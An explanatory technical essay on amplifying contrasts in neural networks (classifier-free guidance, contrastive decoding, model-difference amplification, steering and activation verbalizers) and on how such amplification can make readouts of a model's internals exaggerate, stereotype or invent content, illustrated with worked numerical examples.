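# Does amplifying a contrast make readouts of a model's internals exaggerate or invent content?

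## What does it mean to amplify a contrast, and how is it used to read a model?

Amplifying a contrast is a way of controlling neural networks and, more recently, of inspecting them. The method takes two signals that differ in some known respect, such as a model's predictions with and without a prompt, or its outputs before and after further training. It subtracts one signal from the other, amplifies the difference, and adds it back. Image generators depend on this step for much of their quality. Language model researchers borrowed it to keep text on a topic or to change a model's manner. Some auditors now use it to read a model. When training has left a difference too faint to notice, they amplify it and examine the output. The model may never have produced that output unaided, so the auditor has to work out how much of it was there before the amplification.

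### Activations, logits and sampling

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each. Each layer adds to the values in that list. The running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, or a latent when someone is trying to read it. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter.

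A diffusion model, the common kind of image generator, starts with pure noise. At each step it predicts the clean image and moves part of the way toward it. That prediction is also a list of numbers, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

### The common formula

The methods that follow share one line of algebra:

amplified = reference + w × (signal − reference)

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, write image guidance in this form, where w is the scale. At w = 0 the formula returns the reference, at w = 1 it returns the signal, and in between it blends the two. Above 1 it goes past the signal, away from the reference. For example, if the signal is 3 and the reference is 2, a scale of 7.5, the published value for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, gives 9.5. The formula multiplies the whole difference between the signal and the reference by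 w, including any part that comes from noise or from one model being worse than the other.

In classifier-free guidance (CFG), the signal is a diffusion model's prediction given a label or caption, and the reference is its prediction without one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, obtained both from a single network by randomly blanking out the label during training. They wanted an adjustable trade-off between the variety of the images and the quality of each one. In a variant called autoguidance, the reference comes from a smaller or less-trained version of the same model, which can also be given the caption.

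*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied the idea to language models, using the logits with the prompt as the signal and the logits without it as the reference. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), does nearly the same with a supplied document, giving the largest boost to tokens that become much more likely when the document is included.

Contrastive decoding uses two models, a strong "expert" and a weak "amateur". The original version, in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), scores each token by the log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the amateur's. The common formula tends towards this score as w grows without limit and the difference swamps everything else. Used alone, the score can favor absurd tokens. If the expert gives a sensible token a probability of 0.5 and the amateur gives it 0.25, the ratio is 2, but an absurd token with probabilities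 of one in ten thousand and one in ten million has a ratio of 1,000 and would win. A plausibility constraint therefore admits only tokens to which the expert gives a high enough probability. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) kept the constraint but used a finite scale, multiplying the expert's logits by 1 + β and subtracting β times the amateur's. The 1 + β keeps the strength of the contrast separate from the overall size of the logits, which also affects how random the output is.

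Model-difference amplification compares a model with an earlier version of itself. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, Goodfire, 2025) takes a model's logits after some training and adds α times their change since before that training. It then samples a token from the result, gives that token to both versions, and repeats. The resulting text is meant to show what the model would write if training had pushed it further in the same direction. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses the comparison, using the original model as the signal and the safety-trained one as the reference, so that failures the safety training suppressed become common enough to count.

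| Method | Signal | Reference | Scaled quantity | Usual name of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance, images | prediction with the caption | prediction without it | predicted image or noise | w or γ; in Ho and Salimans, w − 1 |
| Autoguidance | stronger model | weaker version of it | predicted image or noise | w |
| Guidance for text | logits with the prompt | logits without it | logits | γ = w |
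| Context-aware decoding | logits with the document | logits without it | logits | α = w − 1 |
| Contrastive decoding | expert's logits | amateur's logits | logits | β = w − 1; none in the original |
| Model-difference amplification | model after training | model before training | logits | α = w − 1 |

The names in the last column are easy to confuse. Multiplying out the brackets shows that (1 + α) × signal − α × reference is the common formula with w = 1 + α, so a paper's α or β is often only the extra weight, w − 1. Ho and Salimans call that extra weight w, so their w is one less than the w used here. The γ in *A Priori Sampling of Transition States with Guided Diffusion* (2026), for diffusion models, and in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), for text, is the same as w here. In contrastive decoding, α is usually the threshold of the plausibility constraint and is unrelated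 to the scale. The quickest check is to find the value at which the formula gives just the signal. The symbol is w if that value is 1 and w − 1 if it is 0.

Equal values of w can still produce different amounts of change. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that one unit of α is the size of whatever change the training made, so the same α shifts the logits by different amounts for different fine-tunes (models that someone has trained further for a purpose). Goodfire used α = 0.3 on models fine-tuned partly on bad medical advice and α = 20 on a model's early training checkpoints, where the change to be amplified was still tiny.

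Such a difference can also be used without amplified sampling. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base over ordinary web text, notes which tokens' logits rose most at each position, and lists the tokens that appear most often among these. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour "cake" in passages unrelated to food. This method doesn't require choosing a scale, because it doesn't generate text from amplified logits.

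### Why steering has no natural scale

Steering changes a model's activations while it is writing. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. They gave the model each question twice, once ending in the answer letter that displays a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and once ending in the letter that displays its opposite. They subtracted the activation at the second letter from the activation at the first, then averaged the differences over many such pairs. During generation, they multiplied the averaged vector by a coefficient and added it at every token position after the user's prompt.

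The vector is a signal minus a reference, but it is added to an activation from a third text, such as a request for travel advice. A coefficient of 1 adds the gap between two answer letters in a quiz, and there is no reason to think this is the true amount of sycophancy for that request. More extreme quiz questions might give a longer vector, and a coefficient of 1 would then add a larger push. So a coefficient of 0 means no steering, but there is no known equivalent of w = 1. Rimsky and colleagues report that very large or small coefficients often make the model perform much worse, which limits the usable range. In one experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) fix the size of the push as a fraction of the length of the activation it is added to. This makes coefficients easier to compare,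 but it doesn't show which one would correspond to w = 1.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs a base model and its fine-tune on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tune's at a middle layer, and averages the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. The experimenters then take one of these averages, δ, and add α × δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answers ordinary chat prompts. Because the fine-tuned model already contains the change once, the result is roughly the base activation plus w × δ, where w = 1 + α and the unmodified fine-tuned model is at w = 1. This is only approximate, since δ is an average over the openings of other texts and the experimenters add it at every position of a new one. To choose α, they search for the largest value at which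 a second language model still judges the output coherent, so the auditor reads text produced close to the strength at which it would become incoherent.

### Patchscopes and verbalizers

Steered text shows an activation's influence indirectly. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced, has a model put one activation into words. Take a latent for purple broccoli, the example that Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, use:

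1. Run the model on a source prompt, "Here is a purple broccoli", and save the activation at "broccoli" from a chosen layer.
2. If needed, transform that activation, for instance to fit a different model.
3. Run the model on a target prompt that contains a placeholder token, such as "The color of x is green or purple?", as far as a chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation at x with the saved one, and let the model carry on from there and write its answer.

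The target prompt can be much more open-ended, as in "Tell me facts about X". After the activation is copied, the source prompt has no further influence, so anything in the output that is specific to the source prompt must have come through the activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information the activation did not hold.

Amplification can be applied to the inserted activation or to the logits. *Narrow Finetuning* replaces the saved activation with an activation difference, multiplied by a number λ before it is inserted. Gong and colleagues scale the logits, taking their signal from the prompt with the patched placeholder and their reference from the same prompt with the plain word "broccoli" in that spot. The reference captures what the model would predict for any broccoli.

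A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. Patchscopes uses an unmodified model for this, while other methods train one. The models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learn to answer questions about activations, such as what tone an assistant has been told to adopt. Natural language autoencoders learn to write descriptions that a second network can use to rebuild the activation.

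Verbalizers can also take activation differences as input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) rescale every vector to one fixed length before passing it to the verbalizer. Multiplying the difference by ten beforehand therefore has no effect, and a tiny change reaches the verbalizer at the same size as a large one. The rescaling is in effect an amplification, by whatever factor brings the vector to that length. The verbalizer's description may still be right about the kind of change, but its input no longer contains evidence of the change's size.

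### Ways for a readout to go wrong

A readout is any output, usually text, that someone takes as evidence of what an activation or a trained model contains. It is faithful if both its content and its strength match what is there. For example, if the latent encodes only a broccoli and its purple colour, "a purple broccoli" is a faithful readout.

"An intensely violet vegetable, purple to the core" is an exaggeration because the colour is present but less intense than described. Amplification can also exaggerate frequency. If a fine-tuned model mentions purple broccoli once in ten thousand replies and its amplified version mentions it constantly, the amplified version overstates how often a real topic comes up. Goodfire say that their method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs and should be used to detect the behaviour, not to measure its frequency.

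In the description "a purple broccoli on a market stall in Palermo", the stall and the city are invented, because the latent contained neither. People usually call it confabulation when a verbalizer produces such details in fluent prose.

Stereotyping means collapsing varied content onto the most typical version of a concept. A single wrong readout of "green broccoli" could have other causes, so the pattern shows only across several latents, when purple, yellowed and frostbitten broccoli are all read out as green. Gong and colleagues observed the purple case, where the model answered "green" even though the patched activation encoded purple. They measure faithfulness by the show rate, the share of answers that name the attribute given in the source prompt. This measure suits questions with two options, but it can't detect exaggeration or invention because a forced choice between green and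 purple allows neither.

Whether amplification worsens a stereotype may depend on what one subtracts. If one subtracts the plain word "broccoli" from a prompt about purple broccoli, the difference is mostly purpleness, and amplifying it pushes the answer away from green. If one subtracts an empty prompt instead, the difference also includes everything typical of broccoli, so amplifying it could make the answer greener.

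### Encoding, behaviour and control

What a latent encodes, what the model will do, and what a direction can cause are three different questions. The broccoli latent may encode purple even if the model, when asked for a recipe, writes the same one it would have written for a green head. A large enough push along a "purple" direction might fill any recipe with mentions of purple, even if the model's recipes otherwise never mention colour.

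Experiments without any amplification have already shown that what can be read from a model's activations can differ from what drives its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but swapping those activations for others no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for truthful and deceptive answers. Many of the features that a probe weighted most helped diagnose the behaviour but did not drive it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) treats the assumption that "a direction good for reading is good for writing" as something to test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) pairs readout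 with steering, on the grounds that a model can represent a variable without acting on it.

A verbalizer may also fail to report a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a concept in an activation from a verbalizer's ability to put it into words. If a verbalizer doesn't mention purple, that is therefore weak evidence that purple is missing.

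Patchscopes and verbalizers address encoding, and steering addresses control. Sampling from an amplified model difference seems closest to a test of behaviour, but it tests a model at w = 1 + α that nobody is going to deploy. Reichherzer and colleagues account for this by counting failures where amplification has made them common, estimating how fast the failure rate changes with α, and extrapolating back to the unamplified models.

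## What can the arithmetic of amplification guarantee?

For token probabilities, the effect of amplification follows exactly from the formula. Let p be the probability that a readout gives to a token, and q the probability that the reference gives it. In BALOR, the method that Gong and colleagues use on the broccoli latent, p comes from the patched prompt and q from the unpatched one. The amplified logits are (1 + α) × signal − α × reference, and the softmax takes the exponential of each, so the multiplication becomes a power and the subtraction becomes a division:

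amplified probability ∝ p × (p/q)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each token by the sum over all tokens gives that token's probability.

*Trusting Your Evidence* gives the same rule for context-aware decoding, where the log of p/q is the pointwise mutual information between the document and the token. This measures how much more likely the document makes that token. If the document makes no difference, p equals q for every token, so the ratio is always 1 and changing α has no effect.

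The rule becomes simpler when one compares two tokens, because the total cancels. The log-odds of token 1 over token 2 are the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and amplification changes them to

log(p₁/p₂) + α × [log(p₁/p₂) − log(q₁/q₂)]

This is a straight line in α, and the bracket is its slope. If the readout gives token 1 higher odds over token 2 than the reference does, the slope is positive and every increase in α moves the odds further towards token 1. Gong and colleagues prove this as Theorem 4.1.

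The slope can also be negative. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, derive the same identity for models that answer questions about images, and point out that contrast helps a true answer only if its logit gains more from the subtraction than the false answer's does. A larger α makes the effect larger but doesn't change which answer it favors. On the questions that one method corrected, it raised the logits of the strongest absent object by 16.2 on average, but it raised those of objects in the picture by more, 17.4.

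All of this applies to one token at a time. In a longer answer, each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, and the subtraction isolates the latent only if the same text follows both prompts. Gong and colleagues also tried having the model generate a separate continuation from the reference prompt. The two texts diverged, so the difference between the logits partly reflected the difference between the texts, and the results were less stable.

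### A third colour takes the lead

The theorem ranks pairs of tokens. It does not make the favoured token likely, and it leaves out what the rest of the vocabulary is doing meanwhile. A small example with made-up numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that the reference expects a green broccoli, and that patching in the purple latent moves the answer only part of the way:

| | Green | Purple | Orange |
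|---|---|---|---|
| Reference q | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Readout p (α = 0) | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Ratio p/q | 0.88 | 2 | 3 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| Amplified, α = 4 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Amplified, α = 8 | 0.1% | 19% | 81% |

Without amplification, the answer is green. Purple overtakes green at α ≈ 1.8, as the method intends. But orange has a higher ratio than purple, so each unit of α divides purple's initial sixfold lead over orange by 1.5. Orange overtakes purple when 1.5^α reaches 6, at α ≈ 4.4. At α = 8, the probability that the readout describes the broccoli as orange is about 81%, up from 3% without amplification.

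The theorem holds throughout, since purple gains on green at every step, even while its own probability falls from a peak of about 52% near α = 3.2. A token's probability rises with α only while its log(p/q) is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current amplified probabilities. That average climbs as α grows, until only the token with the largest ratio is above it, and that token's probability approaches 1, however small its p was. Gong and colleagues write that a sufficiently large α gives the token consistent with the source prompt the highest probability. That would follow if there were only two candidates, but with a full vocabulary it also requires that no other token has a higher ratio.

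The arithmetic can't show whether orange is an invention. Its ratio of 3 might come from a real trace of orange in the latent or from a small error in a small probability. If the reference gave orange 2% and green 89%, orange's ratio would fall to 1.5, and at α = 8 the readout would give purple with 98% probability. A change of one percentage point in the reference is therefore enough to change the answer. Rare tokens are the most sensitive to such changes because their q is tiny.

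Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, describe a similar reversal between a large and a small language model, which they call "obvious blindness". Asked a simple question about a flying animal, both models give the obvious answer, "bees", a high probability, but only the large one also gives "invertebrates" an appreciable probability. Subtracting the small model's logits penalises "bees" and promotes "invertebrates", which is a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly.

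They also show that the subtraction would be exactly right if each token's logit changed linearly with the logarithm of model size. The amplified logits would then be those of a larger, hypothetical model, whose size is the large model's size times (large/small)^α. For the 6.9-billion- and 70-million-parameter models they used, α = 1 would imitate a model of about 680 billion parameters. "Bees" breaks the assumption because its logit has little room left to rise. The same reasoning implies that the small model's quirks appear in reverse in the amplified output. If its training text made it more inclined than the large model to write "Biden" rather than "Trump", the contrast pushes towards "Trump", whatever the question.

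If the reference spread its probability evenly over the three colours, the amplified probability would be proportional to p^(1 + α), and at α = 4 green would rise from 79% to 99.9%. The contrast would then only boost the readout's most likely answer, which here is the stereotype. An auditor who gets a confident answer using a vague reference may have learned only which answer was most likely before amplification.

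The problem of improbable winners predates large language models. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop a chatbot from answering "I don't know" so often. They scored each reply by its log probability given the message, minus λ times its log probability without the message. This ranks replies as amplification does, with λ = α/(1 + α), so λ = 0.8 matches α = 4. The subtracted term penalised fluent replies as well as dull ones. In theory, ungrammatical replies should still lose when λ is below 1, because the first term penalises them more heavily, but the system tended to pick them. Li and colleagues then applied the subtraction only to the first few words.

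### How a plausibility constraint blocks the improbable winner

*Contrastive Decoding* gives a real case of such a winner. In a passage where "1961" was a good continuation, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of nearly 40,000 and the highest of any token. The plausibility constraint, which shuts such tokens out, is a test on the expert alone:

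keep token y only if p(y) ≥ β × (the largest p of any token)

All other tokens get a probability of zero, and the contrast then determines the choice among the rest. The original paper sets this threshold to 0.1, and *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) calls it β.

The constraint also prevents errors on easy predictions. When a model has written "unic", the next piece of the word is almost certainly "orn", and both expert and amateur give it a probability of about 0.99. Its contrast is therefore close to zero, and a bad continuation could score higher. With the constraint, "orn" is the only token left, so it is chosen. Without the constraint, the original method produced gibberish.

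In the broccoli example, β = 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.1 × 79% = 7.9%, which excludes orange (3%) and keeps purple (18%). At α = 8, the readout then answers purple with a probability of 99.4%. If the latent holds only purple, the constraint has stopped the readout from inventing orange but not from exaggerating purple, which had a probability of only 18% before amplification. Any β between about 0.04 and 0.22 keeps purple and drops orange. A higher β drops purple too, so the answer is green at every α.

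Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a high enough cutoff of this kind removes every token whose true probability, meaning its probability in language as people write it, is zero. Suppose a model never underestimates the log probability of any token by more than δ. Because probabilities add up to 1, it can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ), so a cutoff at or above that value is high enough. The bar of 7.9% would meet this condition if the model never gave a token less than about 92% of its true probability. This guarantees that each surviving word is a possible continuation, but not that the latent contains what the word describes.

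A cutoff also removes tokens that belong. Yin and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether a picture contained a cell phone and put 8.8% on "Yes" and 91.2% on "No". The cutoff is a tenth of the top probability, or 9.1%, so "Yes" drops out and the model answers "No" every time. That answer was correct, but it no longer shows the model's uncertainty. The loss can be worse for an auditor. Suppose that a latent raises "purple" from 0.1% to 7% while "green" stays at 79%. A seventyfold increase is strong evidence that the latent is related to purple, yet "purple" falls below the 7.9% cutoff and no value of α can restore it. Amplification is meant for faint content, which the constraint is most likely to discard. An auditor who uses the constraint should therefore look at the excluded tokens and their ratios as well as the text.

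Chang and colleagues note that the constraint reduces the problem with rare tokens but doesn't eliminate it, because a questionable token may be likely enough to pass. They add that a stricter cutoff leaves the output with little variety.

### Amplification as estimation

The algebra above assumes p and q are exact, but both are outputs of an imperfect model and may change when the prompt is reworded. Treating the amplified difference as an estimate lets us ask which multiplier would make it most accurate. The example below uses made-up numbers to illustrate this.

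Let s be the true effect: the shift in the log-odds of purple over green that a faithful readout of the latent would show. The auditor measures s plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and multiplies the result by w, the scale in the common formula. The expected squared error is

(w − 1)² × s² + w² × σ²

The first part comes from overstating or understating the effect, and the second is the noise, which the multiplier scales up as well. The total is smallest at

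w = s² / (s² + σ²)

which is below 1 whenever there is any noise. With s = 2 and σ = 1, the best multiplier is 0.8 and the expected squared error is 0.8. Leaving the difference alone gives an error of 1. At w = 5, which is α = 4, the error is 89. If noise is the only thing wrong with a readout, the auditor should shrink the difference, and amplifying it makes the estimate worse.

The answer can change if the readout systematically understates the effect. A patched latent has to compete with the model's habits, which is presumably how a purple broccoli comes to be read as green. Suppose that only a fraction k of the effect gets through, so that the auditor measures k × s plus noise. The best multiplier is then

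w = k × s² / (k² × s² + σ²)

With no noise at all this is 1/k, which simply undoes the attenuation. With noise it is always smaller. The table gives the best w for a true effect of s = 2:

| Fraction k that gets through | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

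In the column for σ = 0.5, the best multiplier rises as the readout gets weaker and then falls again, because a very weak signal is mostly noise. In the last column it never exceeds 1. With a little more algebra, we can show that the best w is at most s/(2σ) for any k, so amplification improves the estimate only if the noise is less than half the size of the true effect. For w = 5 to be the best multiplier, the true effect must be at least ten times the noise. For w = 9, the point at which orange won, it must be at least eighteen times the noise.

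The size of the noise depends on the reference. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu et al., 2025) analyses the errors in amplified logits when a stronger model is the signal and a weaker one the reference. If the two models' errors are independent, both add noise. With errors of equal size and α = 4, the typical error grows 6.4-fold. If the two models make identical errors, the subtraction cancels the increase and the error stays the same size. It can shrink if the weaker model makes the same mistakes more strongly. *EpiCoDe* therefore recommends a reference close to the signal. The patched and unpatched prompts of a readout run through one network and differ in one place, so they probably share many errors. Any error that the patch itself introduces is only in the patched run, so amplification multiplies it by 1 + α.

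*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that a fixed multiplier helps only where a signal is too weak. It tested context-aware decoding, which amplifies the influence of a supplied document, at α = 1 on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In one set of questions, the documents had been altered to contradict what the model had learned, so the model tended to give them too little weight. Amplification raised accuracy on these questions from 48% to 78%. On ordinary trivia questions, also asked with documents, the same α lowered accuracy from 86% to 40%.

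Wang and colleagues then let α vary from token to token, setting it to a measure of the distance between p and q that runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 62% on the altered documents and 83% on the trivia, so this removed most of the damage and about half of the gain. It is a sensible safeguard for question answering, but it doesn't measure attenuation, because the distance may be large when the signal has come through at full strength and small when it has been almost entirely lost.

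To estimate k, the auditor needs cases where they already know the right answer from another source, such as latents taken from prompts that state a colour. If readouts of these latents show on average a quarter of the shift they should, and repeated readouts vary little, then a scale near w = 4 is a justified correction. In the broccoli example that means α = 3, which gives purple 52%, orange 29% and green 19%. But using a single α assumes that every comparison between tokens was weakened by the same fraction. A correction calibrated on purple against green may be quite wrong for orange, so the 29% shouldn't count as a finding until someone has tested it separately.

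Without a measured k, a larger scale makes a difference easier to see but no more certain, because multiplying the measurement by w multiplies the effect and the noise equally. Amplification can still save work, since an auditor may need thousands of ordinary samples to see a rare token even once. Averaging reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 readouts with differently worded prompts has a fifth of the noise of a single readout, which in this model raises the limit on the best w fivefold.

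## What happens to images as the guidance scale rises?

The broccoli example used made-up noise and attenuation, but image generators offer real cases. People have run these generators at many guidance scales for years, and researchers can compare the images with the training data. An auditor reading a latent can rarely make a comparison like this.

### One guided step

Partway through generation, the picture is a clean image plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy picture, and the network is trained to predict their average. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the average predicted with the caption and the average predicted without it.

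Suppose that the network predicts a brightness of 0.40 for one pixel without the caption and 0.50 with it. At w = 4.5, the published scale for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the amplified prediction is 0.85. If the noise level is about to fall from 10 to 8, the sampler moves the pixel a fifth of the way from its current value towards 0.85. The network then makes two new predictions from the altered picture, and the process repeats, 40 times in this model. Each overshoot therefore becomes part of the input to the next step. At w = 7.5 the same pixel would be heading for 1.15, which is brighter than white if white is 1. Designers of image generators found early on that large scales push pixel values to their limits. (Most current models work on a compressed version of the picture, but the arithmetic is the same.)

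### Guidance doesn't sample the sharpened distribution

For a single token, amplification multiplies the probability p by (p/q)^α. In the usual account, guidance does the same to whole pictures. If p(x) is the density of picture x given the caption and q(x) is its density without one, guided samples are supposed to follow a sharpened distribution proportional to p(x)^w × q(x)^(1 − w). This would help anyone using guidance as a readout, because a picture would gain probability only by being better evidence of the caption.

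The sampler works on noisy images, so to sample the sharpened distribution it would have to sharpen first and then add noise. Guidance instead sharpens versions of p and q that are already noisy, which gives a different result at every noise level above zero.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guided samples also differ from samples of the sharpened distribution. Its example uses two classes of numbers that never overlap, say one from −2 to −1 and the other from 1 to 2. Every number between 1 and 2 certainly belongs to the positive class, so none is better evidence for that class than any other, and the sharpened distribution is the same at every scale. But guided samples crowd towards 2, the point farthest from the other class. As the scale rises, the chance of a sample landing outside a band just below 2 falls exponentially, though the band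 itself narrows very slowly.

In the noisy stages, the two classes blur together. A number near 1 could then have come from either class, while a number near 2 is more likely to have come from the positive one, so the contrast keeps pushing samples outwards. Chidambaram and colleagues assume perfect predictions for this result, so the exaggeration can occur without any error in the model. Someone who saw only the guided samples would conclude that the positive class consists of its most extreme members.

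### Features move outwards and samples bunch together

Real references are far from perfect, since image generators make much worse pictures without a caption than with one. Starting from this observation, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, model the captioned pictures as several clusters, one for each kind of picture the caption allows, and the reference as a single featureless blob centred between them. The clusters are all equally far from that centre and have the same spread as the blob. Under these assumptions, the researchers can write down the exact distribution of guided samples.

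Guidance multiplies both the distance of each cluster from the common centre and the variance within each cluster by γ (the paper's symbol for w). This magnifies whatever sets one kind of picture apart from the average. The sampler would produce exactly these magnified clusters only if it started from noise with γ times the usual variance. It starts from ordinary noise, which has fewer extreme values, so the result also carries a weight. This weight is highest for the picture that the sampler would produce from noise of exactly zero, and it falls as the starting noise moves away from zero.

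Their one-dimensional example has captioned clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and a reference centred at 0. At γ = 3, the magnified clusters are centred at −9 and 9, each with a variance of 3. The extra weight then pulls samples back towards 0, the point that zero noise leads to. In the positive cluster, it multiplies the density by 1.66 at one standard deviation below 9 and by 0.24 at one standard deviation above. About 24% of the positive samples end up above 9, compared with half without the extra weight.

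The table compares the positive half of the guided samples, calculated from the exact formula of Pfrommer and colleagues, with the distribution that guidance is supposed to sample. Each range covers the middle 50% of the values.

| γ | Sharpened distribution: median | Middle half | Guided samples: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.3 to 3.7 | 3 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.3 to 9.7 | 8.1 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
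| 10 | 30 | 29.3 to 30.7 | 27.0 | 25.6 to 28.2 |

At γ = 3, the sharpened distribution describes the captioned data badly, since its clusters are three times their true distance from the centre. Guided samples are somewhat closer to the centre and more spread out than those clusters, but they are still exaggerated. Three quarters of them lie beyond 7.2, a value that fewer than one in 50,000 unguided positive samples would reach. Guided samples also vary less relative to their size. The middle half spans 45% of the median without guidance, 22% at γ = 3 and 10% at γ = 10.

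Pfrommer and colleagues looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted the samples into clusters and measured how far each cluster moved along the line from the average uncaptioned picture to the cluster's own position at γ = 12. Higher scales pushed samples outwards along this line and had no net effect along randomly chosen lines. Some outward movement was bound to appear because the line leads to where guidance had taken the samples at γ = 12, and this weakens the evidence.

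A second experiment is more convincing because its prediction could have failed. It used prompts whose samples split almost evenly between two versions at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. The theory predicts that a higher scale will favour whichever version the zero-noise picture shows. This happened in FLUX-Klein-9B, tested with the same 512 starting noises at every scale. Noise of exactly zero often gave a damaged picture, so only the coarse structure of the noise, which sets the layout, was removed. Some samples kept the other version even at high scales, which the theory also predicts, because the pull towards the zero-noise picture has a limit however large γ becomes.

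The caption favored neither left nor right. This matters for readouts because, to an auditor who saw only the guided pictures, the growing majority would have looked like the model's preference for that caption. The majority actually came from the sampler. Varied outputs had collapsed onto the version that an average starting noise happens to lead to, and that version was "typical" only in this sense.

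### Does the overshoot disappear in high dimensions?

Theory in one dimension may exaggerate the problem for real pictures, which have many thousands of dimensions. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) simulated two classes shaped like round clouds in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, using guidance scales up to w = 16 and 10,000 samples each time. In two dimensions, guided samples overshot the centre of their class and varied less than they should. In 200 dimensions, both errors nearly disappeared.

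Their explanation divides generation into two stages. In the first, the noisy image could still become either class, and guidance moves it towards the requested one faster. In the second, the image clearly belongs to that class. In high dimensions the classes hardly overlap by then, so the predictions with and without the label are the same. Guidance multiplies the difference between them, which is zero, so raising the scale doesn't change the details, which form in this stage. Guidance also acts only along the line between the two class centres.

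The argument depends on two conditions that real systems often don't meet. The first is that the classes stay well separated as the number of dimensions grows, which is doubtful when the contrast is between captions that differ only slightly in meaning. The second is that both predictions are exactly right. Two imperfect predictions will differ a little even when the true difference is zero, and guidance multiplies that error at every step.

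Chidambaram and colleagues study data that lie in two separate intervals. In this setting, strongly guided samples first move past the edge of the class and then return. While they are outside, the network has to make predictions about inputs it almost never saw in training. For any prediction error above zero, they construct a case in which a large enough scale leaves nearly all the samples outside the data. The scale at which their proof guarantees this grows extremely slowly as the error shrinks, roughly with the square root of a double logarithm, so in such a case a far more accurate network would allow hardly any more guidance. They prove only that such cases exist, so not every network necessarily behaves this way. Still, the result accounts for the common experience that pictures become distorted beyond a certain scale. As a practical limit, they propose using the largest scale at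 which samples don't move outside the class and come back.

The stranded samples are invented, since no picture of either class looks like them. Samples crowded against the edge of the class are only exaggerated. The same procedure produces both, and the guidance scale at which exaggeration gives way to invention depends on errors the user can't see.

### Guidance on tokens

The image generators most like a text readout are those that build pictures out of tokens from a fixed list, because a token, unlike a pixel, can't go past its proper value. Some of these generators choose one token at a time, like a language model. Others start with every position blank and fill in a few each round. Pfrommer and colleagues note that guidance is standard in both kinds.

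At each position the generator has actual probabilities, so the rule p × (p/q)^α holds exactly, without noise. But the finished sequence still doesn't follow the sharpened distribution. For example, with made-up numbers, a two-word description of a vegetable might start with "fresh" or "cooked", each with a probability of 50% in both the signal and the reference. After "fresh", the signal gives "purple" 90% and "green" 10%, while the reference gives each 50%. After "cooked", both give each colour 50%.

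At w = 3, sharpening the probabilities of the four complete descriptions puts 74% on "fresh purple". Applying guidance at each token puts only 50% on it, because each first word has the same probability in the signal as in the reference, so amplification doesn't change those probabilities. Guidance at that step doesn't account for the much stronger contrast that follows one of the two words. After "fresh", the generator adds "purple" almost every time.

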